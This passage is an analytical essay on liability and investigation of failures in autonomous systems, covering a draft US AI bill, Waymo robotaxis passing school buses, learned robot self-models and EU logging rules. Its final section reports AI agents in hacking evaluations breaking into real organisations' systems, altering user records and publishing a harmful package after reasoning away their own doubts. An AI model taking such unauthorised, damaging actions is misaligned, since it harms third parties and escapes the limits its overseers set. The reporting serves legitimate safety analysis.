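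The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter regulation of AI, wants to remove the need to prove a defect because, it argues, victims cannot prove one hidden in a developer's design and training choices. Its model bill would make developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, strictly liable. It would also void contracts that make somebody else cover the developer's losses, and give victims six years to sue after discovering the injury. *Benavides* shows that the institute's argument is too sweeping for cars, because plaintiffs can often point to a missing safeguard. The argument is more persuasive for general-purpose models, because they can cause harm in many settings and there may be no agreed list of safeguards they should have.

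The SAFE AI Act is a proposal for federal safety requirements on frontier models. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

Under a rule like that, which makes liability depend on the action being unintended, evidence that nobody intended or expected what the model did would help the victim, whereas in a negligence case it helps the developer. If the rule required neither carelessness nor a defect, the victim also would not have to identify the stage at which the model went wrong.

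The developer's liability depends heavily on whose intention counts. If a customer tells a model to break into a rival's computers, the customer intended the action but the developer did not. If the model breaks in on its own initiative while carrying out a harmless task, neither of them intended it. The case for making the developer pay is much stronger in the second situation because there is no culpable customer to sue. The meaning of "action" could also be disputed. A model that deletes a stranger's files has clearly acted against a third party, but it is less clear whether a model has done so if it gives an engineer a wrong friction coefficient and the resulting robot hits somebody.

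The sponsors probably have computer break-ins most in mind. When they published their outline in November, Jacobs complained that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Ordinary product liability fits such incidents poorly because it developed mainly around injuries and damaged property. American courts often refuse to award product-liability damages for purely financial losses, such as the cost of investigating a break-in.

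The act would set a minimum that states could exceed, so it would not displace laws like California's. It has one Republican sponsor, Maloy, and remains a draft. Hashim and colleagues note that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

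## Waymo robotaxis and stopped school buses, 2025 to 2026

*Benavides* reached a jury because the crash had killed one person and badly injured another. When Waymo's robotaxis drove past stopped school buses in 2025 and 2026, there were no reported collisions, so no injured person could sue the company. Two federal agencies and a school district with cameras on its buses had to find out what had gone wrong.

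Texas law requires drivers to stop and remain stopped while a school bus is showing its stop signals, which are flashing red lights and stop signs that swing out from the side of the bus. The rule protects children a driver may not have seen yet, so a car can break it without coming close to anyone.

### From Atlanta to Austin

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo approached a stopped school bus in Atlanta from a side street. It stopped, then drove across the front of the bus and down its left side, passing near children getting off. NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE25013 on 17 October. In its opening summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency judged that similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. Waymo said that the bus was partly blocking a driveway and that the bus's lights and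 stop sign were not visible to the car, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*.

The Atlanta incident prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to check its own recordings. Ekbatani (2026) reports in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that all 519 of the district's buses carry cameras that film illegal passing. No bus driver had reported a Waymo to the district, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, but the recordings showed repeated violations.

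By 20 November 2025, the Austin school district had found 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. The district's lawyers wrote to Waymo in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), describing a car that drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. They demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. According to a report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Waymo refused and did not answer when Reuters asked why.

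### The August update

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December, covers 3,067 vehicles and gives the company's explanation. Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do, and most of the fleet received it in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the road.

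According to Waymo, the feature had never had this effect before. The new prediction method may even have been better on average, but combining it with the feature created the danger. Ariane 5 was lost in a similar way, when old code ran on a new trajectory. In Wang and colleagues' scheme, the error entered with an update, first appeared in the prediction and affected the driving through the planner, which ranked moving out of the way above staying still.

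Waymo does not say in the report whether the prediction method is a trained network. Cruise's was, so Waymo's may well be too. The ranking could be a written rule, a number that engineers adjust or something the system learned, and the fix depends on which it is. Engineers can rewrite a rule so that waiting for a stop arm always outranks making way for other vehicles, and a reviewer can read the change. If the ranking is learned, they have to retrain the network or put a constraint around it, then test whether the cars behave differently. Waymo's description of the remedy, that the system "does not prioritize moving to avoid impeding vehicles" over waiting for the bus, is consistent with all three possibilities.

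In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman says he would expect end-to-end machine learning, in which training shapes the whole path from sensor data to driving, to have trouble with rare situations that have unusual rules. For example, a stop sign on a bus means something different from one on a post. He discusses this as a possible explanation but does not claim that it caused the incidents.

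Waymo's explanation also does not account for some violations. The company linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, but Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by then. Atlanta's schools counted nine "since May 2025", according to Education Week (2026), which is three months before the release Waymo blames. Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, the day of the Atlanta incident, but names no city and describes a car that slowed to 5 miles per hour, not one that stopped. If this was the Atlanta car, the company has given two explanations for its behaviour.

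### Violations after the fix

Waymo told the Austin district on 5 November that software updates were in place. The district counted five violations after that date and concluded that the updates were not working. Waymo's assurance was premature, because the company only began installing the fix on 5 November and finished on the 17th. The 19 recordings run from 19 August to 14 November, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, so all five cars could still have been running the old software, and these incidents cannot show that the fix failed.

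Later violations are harder to explain away. On 1 December, a Waymo passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. Early that month, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and the company tested two cars there for four hours. A district official told Ekbatani that two or three more violations occurred after the test. By mid-January, the total was 24. The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026.

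### One wrong answer on 12 January

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from 3 March, describes one of these later incidents. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. The street has two through-lanes in each direction and no divider. It was daylight and the weather was clear. The bus's red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out.

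An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then passed the bus. The Waymo sent a question to the company's remote assistance staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car drove by. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. The car behind the Waymo followed, becoming the sixth vehicle to pass the bus.

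In this failure, the car waited until it had an answer, whereas in the one described in the recall report, the software alone determined that the car should drive on. Waymo's remedy prioritized waiting for a bus with active signals over clearing the road. But the system's query was whether this bus had active signals, so once the answer was "No", the remedy presumably no longer applied.

The driving software should have been able to recognise flashing lights and two extended arms on a clear morning without help. It did at least stop the car and send a question. The NTSB does not report what the software had detected, how confident it was or why it sent the question, so it may have recognised the signals and sent the question only for confirmation. But the stop arms remained out as the car drove past, so its cameras could still have provided evidence that the answer was wrong.

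The question was badly designed. It combines two conditions, that the vehicle is a school bus and that its signals are on, and "No" is the correct answer if either is false. An assistant who sees a school bus but can't make out its lights has no obvious reply, and the NTSB does not mention whether "unsure" was an option. A hasty "No" also lets the car proceed, whereas the same answer to "Are the stop arms folded in?" would have kept it stopped.

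The assistant's false answer was one cause of the violation. Whether the assistant was careless depends on things the NTSB has not published, such as the quality of the video, the time available, the number of other cars waiting for help and the training Waymo provided. Four drivers had already passed the bus, which could have suggested that its signals were off. Someone who supplies one word from another state would be easy to blame, and Elish's moral crumple zone fits this assistant better than it fits Rafaela Vasquez, who was in the car and had a brake pedal.

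That leaves the policy of letting the answer prevail. Suppose a car's own sensors make it 95 per cent likely that the signals are active, and assistants answer such questions wrongly 2 per cent of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the probability that the signals are active after a "No" is

(0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.28.

If the system combined its sensor evidence with the answer it received, it would calculate a 28 per cent chance that it was about to pass a loading bus, and would remain stopped. If it discarded the sensor evidence when the answer arrived, that figure would be 2 per cent. Combining the two matters less when the sensors are uninformative. Had they indicated a 50 per cent chance, both methods would give 2 per cent.

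Other companies say that their vehicles can overrule such advice. Answering Senator Edward Markey's questions about remote staff, Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks follow a suggestion only when they can find a safe way to do so. May Mobility told Markey that its system can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. These safeguards might not have helped in Austin. If "safe" means only that nothing is in the vehicle's path, the check would allow a car to pass a loading school bus as long as no child had stepped in front of the car.

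On the evidence so far, most of the error came from Waymo's policy and the question put to the assistant. People will sometimes misread a video, and a company that relies on their answers has to plan for this. If the car had waited for the bus's stop arms to fold, the assistant's mistake would have had no effect, and the wait would have delayed an empty car by perhaps a minute. Waymo controlled the software, the question and the rule for using the answer, so it had several chances to prevent the violation, while the assistant had one. The NTSB's preliminary account does not determine the cause, and Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

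### How NHTSA presses for a recall

Federal law lets NHTSA investigate possible safety defects without waiting for a crash, demand documents and order a recall if it finds a defect, though manufacturers often act first. On 24 November 2025, the head of its defects office emailed Waymo about the Austin letter, asking whether the company had stopped driving at the times the district named, whether it had a fix and, if so, whether it planned to file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Eleven days later, Waymo announced that it would file one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025).

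In between, NHTSA had sent Waymo a much longer letter, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It defines the system under investigation to include data and related systems "on or off the vehicle", which includes remote assistance. NHTSA asked what criteria allow the software or a remote assistant to decide to pass a stopped school bus. For each incident, it requested video, the paths the system had planned and predicted, and a brief explanation of the decision. Where the video did not make the behaviour clear, it also wanted further views of perception and planning. Failing to answer could cost Waymo up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million.

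These records are close to what Wang and colleagues think an attribution requires, and a private plaintiff would struggle to get them. The public may not see them either. The space for the answer on complaints and lawsuits is blank in the published copy of Waymo's reply in a separate NHTSA case, about a car that struck a child near a school.

### A recall without a part to replace

Recalls developed around physical parts. A carmaker that has fitted weak brake discs lists the affected cars, writes to their owners and replaces the discs. Waymo owns all its affected cars, so it had no other owners to notify, and it had updated the software on the last one 23 days before it filed the report. Waymo entered the dates of two software releases in the space for production dates. The filing still had some value because it put an explanation on the public record and gave NHTSA a stated remedy to check.

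Checking a change in driving behaviour is harder than measuring a new brake disc, though, because the evidence is how often the cars still make the error. Waymo's report contains no target rate. The release with the fix also changed other behaviour around school buses, and Waymo's cars keep receiving new releases. The software that passed the bus in January may therefore have differed from both the recalled version and its replacement. If any of these updates involved retraining, even Waymo would need tests to establish that an earlier correction had survived. The August release had already broken something that worked before.

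On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its evaluation and opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. The agency wants to know whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

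That finding may be less serious than it sounds, because the period after the fix was much longer than the one before it. Suppose NHTSA had counted 40 incidents in the nine weeks between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the repair, and 60 in the roughly 36 school weeks since. The rate would have dropped from 4.4 a week to 1.7, or by about 60 per cent. Such a fix would have helped, but it would still be a poor remedy for a fault the company had reported as corrected. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which quotes the filing, reports that NHTSA marked the total as confidential, so outsiders cannot do the real calculation.

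Waymo's other recalls over the following year relied less on software alone. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns flooded roads, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns construction zones on freeways. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) describes a third recall.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy |
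|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on while a school bus still had its signals on | New software |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for floodwater on faster roads but did not stop | Limits on where and when the cars drive, until a final fix is ready |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones at speed | New software, better advance information about closures, more remote assistance |
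| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No final fix yet; the cars stay off freeways |

Restricting where the cars drive suits a learned model well because Waymo can keep them away from floods without knowing why the network misjudges floodwater. The restriction also takes effect at once. Waymo imposed its flood limits on the day of the incident that prompted them. More remote assistance is less reassuring after what happened on East Oltorf Street. Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank in all three reports it filed for the December, May and July recalls, although it described the school bus fault elsewhere on the form.

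### Koopman's criticisms and Waymo's replies

Waymo's willingness to keep its cars off flooded roads and freeways makes its refusal of the Austin school district's request harder to defend. Koopman asks what standard a company should use to decide whether to keep driving when it has proof that its cars are breaking the law. He points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking software to avoid the buses. The district's request would have been expensive to meet because it covered more than eight hours of every school day, including both rush hours, but routing the cars around known bus stops would presumably have cost much less.

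Koopman also counts two failed fixes and asks why anyone should believe the next announcement. He roughly estimates that Waymo's cars may be ten times worse than human drivers at obeying school bus signals. Any such estimate is uncertain because it depends on what share of the vehicles that met a stopped bus were Waymo's. The Austin school district records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, or about 3,500 in half a school year. Waymo's 24 violations by mid-January were roughly one in 150 of those. If Waymo's cars also made up one in 150 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, they were about as bad as other drivers. If they made up one in 1,500, Koopman's estimate is right. NHTSA asked Waymo how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, but no answer is public.

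Waymo replied in December 2025 that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. It also claimed five times fewer injury crashes overall, according to TechCrunch. Even if both figures are right, they don't measure how the cars behave around stopped school buses. A car can be much safer than a person on ordinary streets and worse beside a school bus, where violations are common and collisions rare. Miles driven before August 2025 are also weak evidence about software released that month. The crash record is a good reason not to take the cars off the road altogether, but the district had asked Waymo to do so only during certain hours.

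In November 2026, Waymo said that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports the same claim. A violation can lead to a citation only if it is detected. Austin's cameras detect violations automatically, but Koopman notes that the Atlanta reports depended on witnesses, and Waymo's first known event led to no citation. The period since March also includes the summer holidays. Still, if Austin's cameras recorded nothing citable over several months of term, the cars there have probably improved.

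The penalties for the violations themselves have been small. Austin mails each ticket to the registered owner, which is Waymo, so nobody has to decide whether the software, an engineer or a remote assistant was driving. At $300 a ticket, all 24 violations would have cost the company $7,200. Koopman argues that a human driver with dozens of such offences would probably have lost their licence. He proposes a points system under which a robotaxi company that kept breaking the same rule would have to stop driving in the conditions where it broke that rule.

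## Robots that learn a model of their own bodies

Waymo's engineers decided when to release the software that made its cars drive past school buses. A robot that keeps learning can change its world model overnight, without an engineer releasing anything. Some of the clearest experiments on this concern self-models, which are robots' learned models of their own bodies and how they move. Hod Lipson, a roboticist at Columbia University, has worked on self-models with various colleagues for about twenty years.

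### From a four-legged robot to an arm on video

Engineers usually give a robot a model of its own body, with measurements such as the length of each link and the axis of each joint. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006), in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, built a four-legged robot that had to work out its own structure. It moved its motors, recorded how its body tilted, and searched for simulated bodies that would have produced the same readings. Several bodies usually fitted, so the program next chose the movement on which their predictions differed most. After 16 movements, the robot used the best-fitting body to devise a way of walking. When the researchers removed part of a leg, it revised its self-model and found another gait.

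Bongard told Scientific American that earlier robots might have needed hundreds of thousands of trial movements to recover, and that a planetary rover could fall off a cliff in the process. The 2006 self-model was a simulated body made of separate parts, so a person could easily see that half a leg was missing.

In 2019 Robert Kwiatkowski and Lipson instead trained a neural network for an arm with four joints. The arm moved at random through about 1,000 trajectories of 100 points each. After less than 35 hours of training, the self-model matched the real arm to within about 4 centimetres, according to the university's announcement, quoted in Slashdot's *Engineers Create a Robot That Can 'Imagine' Itself*. Columbia Engineering reports that the arm moved objects into a container in every attempt when it could recalibrate its position between steps, but in only 44 per cent of attempts without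 outside feedback. An error of 4 centimetres does little harm if something else corrects it. Kwiatkowski and Lipson warned that self-awareness in robots "also implies some loss of control".

Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, modelled the whole arm. Their network takes a point in space x and the joint angles θ, and outputs a distance

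d = f(x, θ),

which is zero when the point lies on the arm's surface. A planner can therefore check a pose before the arm moves, by feeding in points on an obstacle and testing whether the total falls below a threshold. The training data came from five depth cameras, which recorded 7,888 poses at about eight seconds each, or more than 17 hours in all. The result was accurate to about 1 per cent of the arm's workspace. In a simulated test, the self-model predicted that 95 planned paths would avoid an obstacle, and 92 of them did.

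Chen and colleagues then unplugged one of the arm's motors, which left a joint stuck at 90 degrees, and in a separate test attached a plastic stick that extended the arm's reach. In both cases the software detected a jump in its prediction error and searched for the joint angles that best explained the camera images. If one inferred angle kept differing from the commanded angle, that motor was broken; if all the angles matched, the arm had changed shape. With 50 new poses and about eight minutes of retraining, the self-model fitted the altered arm. The method cannot yet handle both kinds of change at once.

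People cannot interpret the network's numbers, but the software can draw the body they describe in 2.4 seconds, and anyone can compare the drawing with the arm. A learned model of a body is easier to check than a learned model of friction because people can see the body it is supposed to represent.

In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023; journal publication 2025), Hu, Lin and Lipson used a single ordinary camera to train a robot arm's model of its own body. Their network predicts which points in space the arm occupies, draws the silhouette the camera should see, and adjusts itself until the predicted and real silhouettes match. They collected 12,000 images of 100 by 100 pixels and kept 2,000 for testing. They then fitted a bent link to imitate damage, which the mismatch between predicted and real silhouettes revealed, and retrained the model on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000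 new images. The team measured the model's errors in the images because it had no way to measure the real arm's shape in three dimensions, so the published figures do not show how many centimetres off the model might be about the arm's reach.

Lipson's group has also studied robots other than arms. *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*, by Hu, Chen and Lipson (2022), describes a legged robot that uses a camera on its body to learn how it moves, and detects damage by comparing its predicted and actual motion.

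The robots in these experiments had help that they would not get in a workplace. Chen and colleagues cut everything outside a preset boundary from the camera data, and Hu and colleagues separated the arm from the background by its colour. In a factory, a second arm or somebody's sleeve could end up in the training data. *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026) tackles the problem of telling a robot's body from others by relating its internal sense of its joints to what its camera sees. In the damage tests on both arms, the researchers also knew what they had broken and supplied the new data. A company selling such an arm would have to write rules for when the arm retrains, on what data, and who approves the result.

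### A hypothetical accident after a repair

The following accident is invented, but its elements come from these experiments. A robot arm packs boxes beside a workbench. A technician replaces its worn gripper with one from the same maker, which is 4 centimetres longer. The arm then moves through 50 poses in front of a camera and retrains its self-model. Few of those poses stretch the arm out fully, and at full stretch the new self-model still places the gripper's tip where the old gripper's tip would have been.

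The maker's update rule accepts a new self-model if its average error over 50 test poses is below 1 centimetre. The error is 0.5 centimetres in 45 of the poses and 4 centimetres in the five at full stretch, so the average is

(45 × 0.5 + 5 × 4) / 50 = 0.85 cm.

The site's operator sees "0.85 cm, passed" on a screen and presses "accept". Nine days later, the arm reaches past the bench at full stretch. The planner is supposed to keep it 3 centimetres short of the edge where people work, but the gripper goes 1 centimetre over and strikes a worker leaning there.

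The maker bears most of the responsibility because it chose an update rule based on average error. An average hides a large error that occurs in only a few poses, as it did with the wet floors. A limit on the worst error, or a required test at full stretch, would have rejected the self-model. The maker can't plausibly claim the problem was unforeseeable, since Chen and colleagues had deliberately lengthened an arm's reach years earlier. Matthias's argument about unpredictable machines doesn't help the maker much either, because the maker chose the test the network had to pass, even though it couldn't have predicted the exact numbers in the network.

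The technician's repair was a cause of the accident, but the technician is not at fault unless they departed from the maker's instructions, for example by fitting an unapproved gripper or failing to enter the gripper's length.

The operator had the authority to refuse the update but no information on which to base a refusal. This is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, since the maker could blame a named person who approved the update. The operator could have made a better-informed decision if the screen had shown the model's predicted arm drawn over a camera image of the real arm at full stretch.

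Suppose the arm made 600 movements in the nine days since the repair, 12 of them at full stretch while nobody was at the bench. In each of those 12, the camera recorded the gripper 4 centimetres beyond its predicted position. If those records went to the maker's servers, the maker had nine days of warning. If they stayed inside the arm, it matters whether anybody had the job of reading them, and whether the maker had told the site about them.

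### What an investigator would need

| Record | What it would establish |
|---|---|
| The self-models from before the repair, after it and at the time of the accident | Whether the error entered with the retraining |
| The poses used for retraining and testing | Whether they covered the arm at full stretch |
| The predicted position of the gripper for the movement that struck the worker | Whether the planner relied on a wrong prediction or ignored a correct one |
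| The observed position of the gripper | How large the error was |
| Part numbers and the repair log | Whether the technician fitted an approved gripper and followed the instructions |
| The approval and the screen that went with it | What the operator could have known |

The self-model in use at the time may be the easiest of these to lose. If the arm retrains every night, an investigator who tests it the next morning will be testing a different model. Keeping copies would take very little storage. Chen and colleagues' self-model is 1.1 megabytes and Hu and colleagues' is 333 kilobytes, so saving the larger one every night for five years would take about 2 gigabytes. An investigator could then give the old and new versions the same joint angles and see where their predictions differ.

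The observed position has to come from a source that does not depend on the self-model. Sensors in the joints measure angles, which software converts into a gripper position. If the software uses the faulty self-model for this, the log will show the gripper exactly where the planner expected it. A camera image or a mark on the bench would be better evidence.

### The ethical black box and staged accidents

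In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots should carry an "ethical black box", like an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously record a robot's sensor readings and relevant internal states, so that investigators could find out what the robot did and why. In 2022 they and two colleagues published a draft open standard for these recorders in social robots, which work among people. The standard covers sensor data, motor commands, and control decisions.

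A recorder is of little use without people who know how to investigate an accident. RoboTIPS, a research project that Jirotka and Winfield ran with colleagues in Oxford and Bristol, developed staged accidents with real robots. Volunteers play the injured person, the witnesses and the investigators, who combine interviews with data from the recorder. In one scenario, a neighbour finds an elderly woman collapsed on the floor while her care robot, which should have called for help, wanders around the room.

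Organisers who stage an accident, instead of waiting for a real one, know the cause and can check whether the investigators find it. The accident with the longer gripper would be cheap to stage with a dummy hand. If investigators with the black box's data blamed the technician, the maker would learn that the box had failed to record something they needed.

The recorder might be missing the self-model's predictions. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *DreamLedger*, point out that such recorders do not capture which decisions depended on which predictions, or how those predictions turned out. Their system records both for a robot arm that pushes objects across a table. Whenever the planner relies on a prediction, the software stores it with a tolerance and later compares it with what the camera records. In one set of trials, the software could reconstruct all 1,062 uses of a prediction, of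 which 949 had a usable outcome. It discarded another 108, for instance because it could not separate the model's error from a sensor's, and five were still open when the trial ended.

### Whether the log would reveal the fault

A log of this kind can hide an error if its tolerance is too wide. With a tolerance of 9 centimetres, at most 0.4 per cent of the predictions in Li and colleagues' warm-up trials failed. When they rechecked stored results against a tolerance of 4 centimetres, 45 of 256 failed. The hypothetical arm's error would pass at 9 centimetres and be borderline at 4. Li and colleagues could recheck the results only because they had kept the measured error for each prediction, not just whether it passed.

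The tolerance was wide because pushed objects slide unpredictably, by about 3.4 centimetres in the tests, so even an accurate model would fail a 2.5-centimetre test about half the time. An arm's own position varies much less, so a maker could reasonably set a limit of 1 centimetre for a self-model.

An automatic alarm might still miss the fault. Li and colleagues' system groups predictions by circumstances, but it normally merges any group with fewer than 25 outcomes into a broader one. The 12 failures at full stretch could therefore be pooled with 588 successes, giving a success rate of 98 per cent.

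A good record can also delay the response to a new problem. In one trial, the arm had 53 correct predictions for cylinders behind it when the predictions started to fail, and the system stopped relying on them only after 12 failures in a row. After a repair, the maker should probably restart the count, because the earlier successes came from a body that has since changed.

Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, tested two models that predict both a robot's actions and the camera images that should follow, and scored how closely the predicted scenes matched the real ones. Successful runs usually scored higher. On the tasks where they did so on average, a successful run outscored a failed one about 77 per cent of the time for one model and 88 per cent for the other. On some other tasks, such as turning on a tap, failed runs scored higher because the robot had stalled,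 and a scene in which nothing moves is easy to predict.

The same thing could happen with the packing arm. Most of its camera image is a bench that never moves, and most of its movements are short, so a score for the whole scene would probably look excellent throughout the nine days. An investigator who checked the log for the position of the gripper's tip at full stretch would find the fault. But anyone reading the log beforehand would be much less likely to notice it, unless the maker had already decided to check that position separately.

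### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, covers industrial robot arms and includes rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". Most of it applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. Sellers may keep selling machines that reached the market lawfully before then, so many of the arms in use will never have had to meet the new rules.

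According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, industry representatives wanted to postpone some requirements, including the one for software logs, until December 2027 because the technical standards were late. A July 2026 amendment did not postpone them, and an official Northern Ireland Assembly note on the amendment still gives the January date.

Several of the rules apply to the packing arm. Its maker must assess hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale as part of the machine's intended evolution, which clearly includes retraining after a change of gripper. The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The control system must also prevent any changes to settings or rules that could create a hazard, including changes the machine makes while learning. On a natural reading, the faulty self-model breaches this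 last rule whether or not the maker was careless. The maker might argue that the numbers in a network are neither settings nor rules, but that would exempt the machines the provision seems meant to cover.

If machine learning performs a safety function in a machine, the maker must involve a notified body, an outside organisation that checks either the product or the maker's quality system. The maker cannot certify that part of the machine on its own.

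The technician's employer could take on the maker's duties by making a "substantial modification". This is narrowly defined as a change that the maker did not foresee or plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that calls for certain further protective measures. Fitting the maker's own gripper would not qualify, but fitting a heavy homemade one might.

The Regulation requires two kinds of log:

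| Log | Contents | Kept for |
|---|---|---|
| Decision data, for self-evolving machines | Data on the safety-related decisions of software that performs a safety function | One year after collection |
| Software log, for machines generally | Interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after sale | Five years after the upload |

It is uncertain whether the decision data or the software log would preserve what the investigator needs. The decision data would have to include the self-model's predictions only if the self-model performs a safety function. In the hypothetical accident it did, because it was supposed to keep the gripper away from people. But a maker could classify it as a planning tool and name a separate emergency stop as the safety system. The software log covers versions that someone has "uploaded", a word that fits a file from the maker better than numbers that changed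 inside the arm overnight. Authorities can also request the source code, but the Regulation defines this as the currently installed version, in a form that people can understand. People can't easily understand a trained network, and the version installed after an accident may not be the one that was running when it happened.

Both logs also exist "exclusively" to show a national authority, if it makes a reasoned request, that the machine meets the safety requirements. These provisions give the injured worker no right to the logs. A compensation claim would depend on other law, including the EU's new product liability directive, which deals with products that keep learning after sale.

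The logging rules may become stricter. The July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, removes machinery from the products directly subject to the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's provisions on automatic logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The Commission could use them to require makers to keep each version of a self-model and the predictions the machine relied on.

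## AI agents that took real systems for a simulation

In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, disclosed four incidents in which its models entered real organisations' computer systems during what their instructions described as a simulation. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks by running software tools. They mistook real systems for simulated ones, a more basic error than the arm's wrong estimate of its own reach in the hypothetical accident.

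All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of hidden information. Developers use these tests to measure a model's hacking skills, so they switch off the safeguards that normally block such work. Irregular, an outside partner, built the test environments. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

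| Model | Runs | What it did | How its written reasoning treated the target | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's data | Part of the exercise | It used up its computing allowance |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Copied and altered a company's user records | Real, but part of the exercise | The system stopped responding, in the run Anthropic studied most closely |
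| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a harmful software package, which ran on 15 outside systems, and entered a security company's database | Simulated | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into a company's system | Simulated, until it recognised a real company | It stopped by itself |

### Who supplied the false belief

Anthropic wrote the prompts that contained the false statement. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its first account of the incidents, Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular and reports that neither company knew about the open connection. Ariane 5 was lost to a similar error, an assumption that passed between organisations untested. The misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular would have been much easier to catch. Anthropic concedes that either company could have checked the connection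 beforehand or read the logs more thoroughly.

The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look. Opus 4.7's fictional target had almost the same name as a real company with a working website. The internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software kept the run going, and the model tried to give up seven more times.

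Wang and colleagues' earliest-stage rule attributes the failure to the false statement and the open connection, and treats the models' later errors as consequences. Anthropic's first view was roughly the same. But the models worked for 10 to 34 hours in each run and kept receiving evidence about where they were. A system that can correct a false premise but doesn't may have a separate fault, which the rule would hide.

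### What the models did with the evidence

Mythos 5 reached the internet around the 30th of its 1,881 actions. Around the 80th, it noted that the public software repository it was using seemed real, and reasoned that publishing a harmful package there would be wrong. It then reasoned its way out of that conclusion. It did not recognise the organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, although they were genuine, and it took the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was staged. The date was correct, but the model presumably found it implausible because its training data came from earlier years.

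In its September assessment, Anthropic says it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received, without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly judged only 1 per cent that way in its reasoning. It had treated 72 per cent as part of the simulation and had not considered whether the other 27 per cent were real or simulated. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly when it saw each result separately, but it failed to do so during the task.

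The internal research model investigated at length whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It counted 31 per cent of the evidence from that period as pointing to a real system, while a separate copy of the model counted 66 per cent.

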